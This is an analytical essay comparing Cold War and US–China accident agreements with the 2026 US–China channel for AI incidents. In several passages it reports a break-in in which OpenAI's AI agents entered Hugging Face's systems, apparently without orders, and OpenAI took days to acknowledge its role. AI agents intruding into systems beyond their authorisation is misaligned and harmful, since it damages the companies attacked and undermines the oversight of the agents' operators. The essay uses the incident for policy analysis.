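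The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (full text from the U.S. Department of State), on September 30, 1971. Each government has to report an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident only if a nuclear weapon might detonate and the event could lead to war. If the weapon is its own, it must try to make the weapon harmless. Each government must also report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or interference with those systems, if either could lead to war. It must announce missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

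Each government also promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental use "as it deems necessary". Nobody would inspect these safeguards, so neither side learned anything about the other's codes, guards or weapons. The agreement removed no missiles, and over the next decade both countries fitted more warheads to the missiles they had.

The preamble still presents the danger as existential, referring to the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind. The only question the negotiators removed from the contest was whether an explosion or an object on a radar screen meant that the other side had attacked.

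### Collisions at sea

Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) describes nearly a decade of dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass by the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew.

American and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose, and pilots practiced mock attacks on the other side's vessels. Both governments feared that these acts could accidentally start a battle. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required commanders to keep clear of the other side's ships, use recognized signals, and take care around ships that were launching aircraft. It also banned simulated attacks and shining lights at a passing ship's bridge. The Federation of American Scientists lists further duties, including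 three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reports on incidents through naval attachés, and annual meetings.

Neither navy had to reveal its missions or admit past harassment, and the agreement did not limit the size of the fleets or their weapons. According to Pedrozo, the number of incidents a year fell from 100 to 40 within two years. Those years were also the high point of détente, which may explain part of the drop. But nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them.

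The annual meetings provide better evidence that the agreement itself changed behavior. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) quotes John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, as saying that when American officers complained of a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

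The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* is less favorable, arguing that each government wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way suited its other strategic aims, and that the agreement did not ease tension between them. Both views fit the record, because two navies can follow each other more carefully without becoming less hostile.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986, started a dispute between the Soviet Union and the West. Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Ronald Reagan criticized Soviet secrecy, and Mikhail Gorbachev accused Western governments and newspapers of spreading lies about the disaster. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear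 accidents.

The convention defines an accident by its effect on other countries. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The government responsible must promptly tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, and give them information that would help limit the harm. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

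In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a long account of the Chernobyl disaster, but they blamed the plant's operators and said too little about flaws in the reactor's design. Rivalry over nuclear weapons eased soon afterward, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Chernobyl may have strengthened Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war, but he had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the explosion.

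### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton apologized and called it a mistake. American officials later said that the CIA had meant to target a nearby Yugoslav arms agency. CIA officers had estimated the agency's position from street numbers, and their databases still showed the embassy at its old address.

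The Chinese government rejected this explanation. Many people in China could not believe that the world's most advanced military had used a bad map. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. The government considered the bombing a violation of China's sovereignty whether or not anyone had intended it.

A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since the previous year. But Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to Clinton for nearly a week.

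By the end of 1999 the United States had agreed to pay China $28 million for the bombed embassy in Belgrade and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. China agreed to pay for the damage to American diplomatic buildings, but the two governments still did not agree on the cause of the bombing.

### The collision off Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died. The damaged American plane landed at a military airfield on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

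Each side blamed the other's pilot, but neither said the collision was planned. The larger argument was over whether the American plane should have been flying over China's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a country controls fishing and other resources. Pedrozo reports that Washington considered military flights in the zone lawful, while Beijing called them a threat to its national security.

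China demanded an apology, and the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. The wording allowed Chinese officials to present the letter as an apology while American officials denied that it was one. The crew went home, but the legal question remained open.

The United States and China had already agreed in January 1998 to hold regular consultations on military safety at sea, but these did not prevent the collision, and the two countries did not hold a special meeting about it until that September. Many experts later proposed copying the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who had worked on the 1998 talks, opposed the idea, partly because he thought China's navy was too weak for such an agreement. That reason is now out of date, since China's navy has become the world's largest by number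 of ships. His legal objection has held up better. A rule about how far a surveillance ship must stay from its target assumes that the ship has a right to be in the area. American and Chinese naval leaders later accepted a nonbinding code for unplanned encounters at sea, but it did not settle who may conduct surveillance where.

### Covid-19 and the laboratory in Wuhan

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 differs from the others because nobody has established that an accident happened. The virus may have spread from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. An escape would be an accident under any ordinary definition, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

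The accusation that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident was still hostile. When Donald Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, promoted the theory in 2020, they were also accusing China of carelessness and of hiding what it knew. A spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry had already suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. After Australia called for an independent inquiry, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine, though it gave other reasons.

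In 2021 China refused a second phase of the World Health Organization's investigation into the origins of COVID-19 that would have included audits of laboratories. In June 2025 the organization's advisers said they still could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the records they had requested.

This case challenges the assumption that governments find accidents easier to discuss than attacks. A government that expects the world to hold it responsible for a pandemic has good reason not to open its laboratories, even if nobody there meant any harm. The refusal then looks like proof of guilt to the government's accusers, although a government might also refuse in order to protect its sovereignty or other secrets.

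### The five tests applied

The table applies the five working tests to each case. The entries for the agreements describe the accident problem, not the wider rivalry.

| Case | What was under threat? | Was there an enemy? | Exceptional or secret measures | Who decided? | Open debate about costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, 1962 | Survival, through an unauthorized launch | No | Secret designs and codes | A few officials | Very little |
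| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | All humankind | No | Secret safeguards | Leaders and negotiators | Very little |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Crews, ships and peace | No | Secret missions | Navies | Mostly between the navies |
| Notification convention, 1986 | Health and environment | No | Voluntary reports on weapons | Governments and technical experts | Some |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Chinese lives and sovereignty | The United States and NATO | Secret targeting records, suspended talks | National leaders | Very little |
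| Hainan collision, 2001 | Chinese security and sovereignty, American access | Each other | Detention of the crew | National leaders | Very little |
| Covid-19 laboratory theory | Public health and national reputation | Each other | Withheld records and secret intelligence | Leaders and intelligence agencies | Some in the United States, little in China |

Only the column on enemies cleanly separates the agreements from the disputes. Secrecy and decisions by small groups appear in nearly every case, including the successful ones. Under the agreements on nuclear weapons, survival remained the issue and the public had little say. The 1986 convention comes closest to normal politics, but it mainly concerns reactors, which governments already regulated under ordinary law.

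Accident agreements between rivals can therefore work without desecuritizing the weapons they cover. They fit Hansen's "change through stabilization", in which a conflict continues in a more manageable form.

### Did détente come first?

The table does not show whether talking about accidents led governments to stop treating each other as enemies, or whether they could only talk this way after they had become less hostile. The timing of the Incidents at Sea agreement supports the second explanation. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Collisions were already dangerous in 1968, so the danger alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union later accepted. The U.S. Naval Institute places the first round of talks in the same week of October 1971 in which the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow. The second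 round ended days before he left.

Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the quick result to practical talks between naval staffs, who stayed out of political attention and needed only two nine-day sessions. This may explain why the talks went smoothly once they began, but not why the Soviet Union took more than two years to agree to hold them.

The 1971 agreement is harder to interpret. It grew out of a working group within the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the main nuclear arms negotiations. A second group worked on improving the hot line between Washington and Moscow, which led to a separate agreement. In August, the National Security Council's then-secret memorandum *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) authorized the American delegation to conclude the accident agreement without waiting for the rest. The two countries signed it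 eight months before the treaty limiting missile defenses and the interim agreement on offensive missiles, so one could argue that it prepared the way for them.

But the political work on those limits had begun earlier. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes a White House under pressure to reach an arms agreement because of opposition to the Vietnam War and doubts in Congress about defense spending. On January 9, 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was already discussing terms with the Soviet ambassador through a private channel unknown to senior American security officials. The accident agreement probably came first because it was easier to finish.

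The 1972 limits also had a different purpose. The historian James Cameron notes that they suited the economist Thomas Schelling's view that arms control should aim at strategic stability, in which neither side would gain by striking first. A government could want such stability even if no weapon ever malfunctioned.

Fear can also lead to cooperation when relations are bad. McNaughton gave his speech soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hot line in June 1963 because messages had traveled so slowly during the crisis. But these were smaller steps than rules for how warships should behave, because the speech needed no Soviet consent and the hot line left each government free to decide what to say.

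The evidence is more favorable to accident agreements in the period after détente ended. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the 1972 rules around the USS Harlan County as it observed a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. According to Winkler, a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing it because the review was the place to complain about violations and a delay might let the Soviets claim that the agreement no longer held.

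The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued on the same modest scale through the early Reagan years. In 1981 the visiting Soviet officers toured the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. Better relations had helped produce the agreement, but it survived after relations worsened because both navies still found it useful.

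No one knows how many wars such arrangements have prevented. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications and test their connection every two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the centers have proved their worth, but concede that their contribution is hard to measure. A year without a crisis may mean that the centers worked or that they weren't needed.

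### What separates the agreements from the disputes

Timing explains part of the difference. Officials mostly wrote the agreements for future accidents, when nobody knew which side would be at fault. In Belgrade and off Hainan, people had already died, and the Chinese public wanted someone held responsible. The notification convention followed a real disaster at Chernobyl, but it covered only future accidents and did not require the Soviet Union to compensate its neighbors for that one. The American and Soviet navies likewise wrote rules without deciding who had been at fault in earlier collisions.

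The parties to the agreements also faced similar risks. Both superpowers had missiles and large fleets, and many governments had reactors, so each could imagine being the victim of another's mistake or having to explain its own. By contrast, American surveillance planes regularly flew near China's coast off Hainan, while Chinese planes did not patrol near California. Rules for safer encounters would therefore mostly have protected an American activity that China wanted to stop.

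In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, even though relations had improved and the two countries had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles two months earlier. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, but the 1972 agreement covered the high seas. The two governments then negotiated a common interpretation of the law on such passage. This sequence suggests that rivals have to agree on who may be where before rules about careful behavior can help them.

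Access to evidence also mattered. Swedish instruments could detect radiation from Chernobyl whatever Moscow said. But the CIA held the records that might have shown why it chose the wrong building, and China controls the laboratory records in Wuhan. In both cases, outsiders had to trust the accused government or reject its account.

Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions is essential, especially since several tend to occur together. They do show that calling an event an accident isn't enough. The Clinton administration immediately called the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an accident, and the Chinese government did not believe it.

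### How AI differs from warheads and ships

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a specific military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about its dangers, and it is changing quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when it shows why an old policy would fail.

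Several of these differences affect the conditions that helped earlier agreements. Warships fly flags, and satellites can watch the places missiles are launched from. Hugging Face could not tell from its own records who was behind the agents that had broken into its systems. A government in the same position might have to rely on its rival's explanation, as China did in 1999.

The 1972 agreement bound two navies. Pedrozo found that most Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, which such an agreement would not have covered. A promise between the American and Chinese militaries would likewise not bind private companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek unless their governments imposed it on them.

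Safety technology may also be harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons. Some AI safety techniques also make a system more useful to an army, whereas a code lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety increases total risk because developers deploy less mature systems sooner. Nuclear locks may have had a milder version of this effect, since they made it easier to justify leaving American weapons in Europe.

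The nuclear agreements of the early 1970s came when each superpower could already destroy the other. Hatz describes a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By contrast, leaders who expect AI to give the winner a decisive advantage may prefer to wait for that advantage before accepting rules that would limit it.

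AI offers better conditions for cooperation than nuclear weapons did in one respect, because AI systems already fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures, provided that companies and governments report them. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so officials have never tested the most important duty in the 1971 agreement. The navies could learn in the same way as AI engineers, because they had dozens of incidents a year to discuss and could see whether a complaint at one meeting changed behavior before the next.

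## The US–China talks on AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have tried since 2024 to set up regular official talks on the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. If accident framing works as its supporters hope, officials should use it in their published texts, and the two governments should then become less hostile toward each other over AI.

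### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summed up the result as "very limited consensus" and no agreement. Afterward, the American government said publicly that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said that it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

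MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts to discuss military AI, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the Chinese delegation was led by a foreign ministry official but also included people from the science ministry and the state planning agency.

The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing national security risks. Beijing could therefore find a meeting worthwhile even if it settled nothing about AI.

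In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It covered one of the worst accidents imaginable, a machine starting a nuclear war, but did not require either government to report anything. Official contact on AI then lapsed. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another dialogue while incidents with advanced AI systems were becoming more common.

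### From Beijing to Manhattan

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on May 19 in a short statement on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Guo spoke of developing AI and governing it better, but did not mention accidents or threats.

The two leaders also adopted a new description of their relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" is vaguer here than in arms control because it describes a whole relationship, but it still suggests that the two rivals expect to remain rivals. Hansen's change through stabilization starts from the same expectation.

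In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. In the end, the two governments held the discussion within their trade consultations, according to the Chinese state radio report *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (环球资讯广播, 2026).

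Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20 and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Bessent did not explain how the system would work. The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026), describes the exchanges as candid and constructive but does not mention his proposal.

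Bessent's wording framed AI failures as a national security matter from the start. It would exclude most accidents, such as a hospital system that recommends the wrong dose. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also covered only events that could lead to war, so a high threshold does not imply bad faith. But a possible nuclear detonation is a physical event that both sides would recognize. Each government defines "national security" for itself, so each could decide whether it had anything to report.

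*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. Both involve people who intend harm, so the proposal was not clearly about accidents either. The Americans also planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

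### One agreement, two texts

On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own version the next day.

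ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints statements from the White House and the Chinese government, whose wording mostly matches. Both governments promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the two countries had already established the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in" November.

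The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, a term that Trump prefers. It also said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's official list of eight results, published by the state broadcaster's news service in *中美达成八点成果共识* (央视新闻, 2026), does not mention a new name. Perhaps Xi accepted the term politely and his officials ignored it, or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

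Aschenbrenner described superintelligence as the prize in a race, but in the fact sheet the word just means AI. An official who receives an English message about an "SI incident" might not know which meaning the sender intended.

Neither text uses the word "accident". The Chinese version uses *shijian*, a neutral word for an event or incident, rather than *shigu*, which means an accident. "Incident" is equally neutral in English and can cover a malfunction, a theft or an attack. Diplomats may well have wanted a neutral word so that one government could call the other before anyone knew what had happened. That is sensible for a crisis line, but the two governments have therefore agreed to discuss AI incidents without agreeing that they are unintended.

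Neither version of the announcement includes Bessent's reference to national security. The negotiators may have widened the channel's scope, failed to agree on a threshold, or kept the announcement short. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

Neither text names an enemy or anything whose survival is at stake. The leaders were a little more specific when they met on September 24. According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report from Russia's state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), Xi said that humans must keep control of AI and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews notes in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Neither leader asked an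 audience to accept emergency measures, so these remarks were not securitizing moves.

Xi also told Trump that the two countries should each develop their own strengths and not guard against each other. A week later a state media commentary, 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), repeated the phrase about guarding. It presented the dialogue as a way to manage risks for all humanity, and criticized technology and trade barriers for raising the cost of innovation and leaving less room for cooperation. China would gain a great deal if the United States removed its chip controls, so Chinese officials also have a competitive reason to speak of shared risk. Their concern about AI may still be sincere, but an American negotiator who hears it alongside a complaint about export controls will probably suspect that it is a bargaining position.

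### What a working channel would need

On November 10 Bessent discussed the talks at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, he said the dialogue would cover ways to assess advanced models before their release and to maintain human oversight. Both subjects fit accident framing better than his September proposal did, because a laboratory can test and supervise a model without having an enemy in mind. More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the channel for rapid warnings as something the two governments planned to set up. There has been no public sign since then that either government has staffed or used it, although officials could use it without telling the public.

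The Hugging Face break-in shows what the channel would have to do. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and the Chinese government had called Washington on the day the victim announced the attack. OpenAI took another five days to publicly acknowledge its role, so American officials might have had no explanation to offer until then. An honest "we don't know yet" would have been better than the silence after the Belgrade bombing, but only if the Chinese government believed it.

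American officials would also have needed OpenAI's records to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Neither version of the September agreement requires a company to hand over such records, or even to tell its own government about an incident.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is mainly concerned with what each government can do domestically. Governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, weigh economic interests against security interests and follow up on what they learn. Without them, an endorsement from two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process".

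Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the military maritime consultations the two countries agreed to in 1998. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a modest precedent because they did not prevent the collision off Hainan, but their survival suggests that meetings can continue when relations are bad.

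The two armed forces have a separate track. According to the Chinese list, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If a military AI system caused an incident, such as a drone straying across a border, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one, and it would help to settle that beforehand.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and reportedly reached an understanding on the role of humans in military decisions. This could extend the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons to other military decisions, where machines already play a larger role. Compliance would also be harder to check, because a soldier who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer formally makes the decision but may exercise little judgment.

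### The rivalry in the same months

While officials prepared these talks, the two governments continued to accuse and restrict each other. On April 23, the White House accused China of stealing American AI laboratories' intellectual property through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). American companies suspected Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers.

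Quartz (2026) reported in July that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models.

The copying dispute escalated on September 8, when three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and that China called the accusation groundless. Bessent rejected a pause in AI development the same day, and twelve days later he proposed the notification system in Manhattan.

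The American negotiators kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that subject. New chip restrictions were then introduced before the Shenzhen meeting, so an accusation or a restriction came shortly before each of the three summits of 2026. Washington may have wanted bargaining power or to reassure Americans who distrust any deal with China. Agencies with different jobs may also have acted without much coordination. Whatever the reason, both the talks and the measures continued.

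Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. He has also opposed global rules on AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A channel between two governments is compatible with that position because it creates no international authority.

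China also has a recent reason to be wary of reporting an accident. A Chinese official asked to tell Washington about a failure in a Chinese laboratory might remember how American politicians used the unproven claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident. The site menu on the White House page that announced the incident channel lists a feature called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19", though a menu is weak evidence about policy, and perhaps no one at the White House connected the two subjects.

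Most of this conduct is not absorption. The copying accusation is about theft, and chip controls began well before the Hugging Face break-in, as an effort to limit China's military and technological progress. Neither depends on the claim that Chinese AI is prone to accidents. The two governments kept the safety talks separate from the rivalry, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

### The five tests applied to words and conduct

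The table covers September to November 2026. The words column is based on the September agreement and what Bessent, Xi and Trump said about it. The conduct column covers the rivalry over AI.

| Test | Words | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What is under threat? | National security for Bessent, human control for Xi, nothing specific in the agreement | The American lead, American companies' models and China's ability to catch up |
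| Is there an enemy? | No | Six Chinese companies and, by implication, their government |
| Are the measures exceptional or secret? | No, though the messages themselves would probably be confidential | Export controls under existing law and an accusation backed by an intelligence agency |
| Who decides? | The two presidents and their economic officials | The White House and security agencies |
| Can people weigh costs against benefits? | Yes, at least on paper, since both texts mention risks and benefits | Not between the two governments, because chip controls were excluded |

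The wording comes close to that of normal politics. In China's list of results, the AI agreement appears between an item on drug enforcement and one on a pair of pandas. The Treasury secretary led the American side in 2026, whereas the National Security Council and the State Department had led it in 2024. Economic officials are used to trading one good against another, so the change might help move AI out of security politics.

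Moving the AI dialogue into economic talks means it could now suffer when trade relations do. The tariff truce between the two countries was due to end on November 10, and the presidents endorsed an extension at the same summit where they agreed on the channel. If the truce had collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also have been handling the tariff dispute.

Judging by conduct gives a different answer, mainly because of the test for an enemy. In their accusation, the security agencies attribute the danger to a hostile Chinese actor. The measures are less clearly exceptional, because the export controls rest on existing law.

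Where the two columns differ, conduct is the better evidence. Bessent could speak of "common threats" at a news conference, but an official who wanted to loosen a chip control would face opposition at home. The tests therefore support the narrow finding that by November 2026 the two governments could discuss AI incidents without calling each other enemies, but still treated each other as rivals over the technology.

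### Sun Chenghao and Manoj Harjani on the channel

Lim and Kok asked several analysts about the American proposal in September. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought it could become the first mechanism between the two countries designed for AI crises. He thought it didn't require "strategic mutual trust", because both sides only have to admit that they are vulnerable to the same dangers. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help officials establish facts and intentions early, when a miscalculation is most dangerous.

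Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agreed that the channel was easily achievable and could build confidence. He doubted that the governments would use it effectively, and noted that private companies had no part in it. He expected that "little will change" in the competition itself, since companies in both countries would keep pressing for an advantage and the security concerns would remain.

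Sun and Harjani could both be right, because Sun is describing what could happen in the first hours of a crisis and Harjani is mostly describing the years between crises. The American and Soviet navies, for example, reduced their collisions while continuing to build warships.

A sharper disagreement is about whether trust must come first. George Chen, a partner at the consulting firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". If he is right, Sun has the order wrong, and the channel will carry little of value until relations improve. Cold War history gives both some support. The Soviet Union did not accept talks on incidents at sea until relations were improving, but it accepted a hot line soon after the Cuban missile crisis.

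How much trust the channel needs probably depends on the message. If a government warns its rival that a dangerous program is spreading across the internet, the rival can check the warning against its own networks, so Sun's argument works well. Chen's argument is stronger when a government says that a domestic company's agents attacked the rival without orders, because the rival has to trust a claim about records it cannot see, unless the two sides have agreed beforehand on what evidence they would show each other.

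Harjani's point about companies applies to both kinds of message, because an AI company will often know about a failure before its government does. The reported American plan to ask laboratories to share threat information would help if the laboratories agreed. But a Chinese company that the National Security Agency has just accused of theft has little reason to describe its failures to American officials, and an American company facing a lawsuit over a break-in also has reason to say as little as possible.
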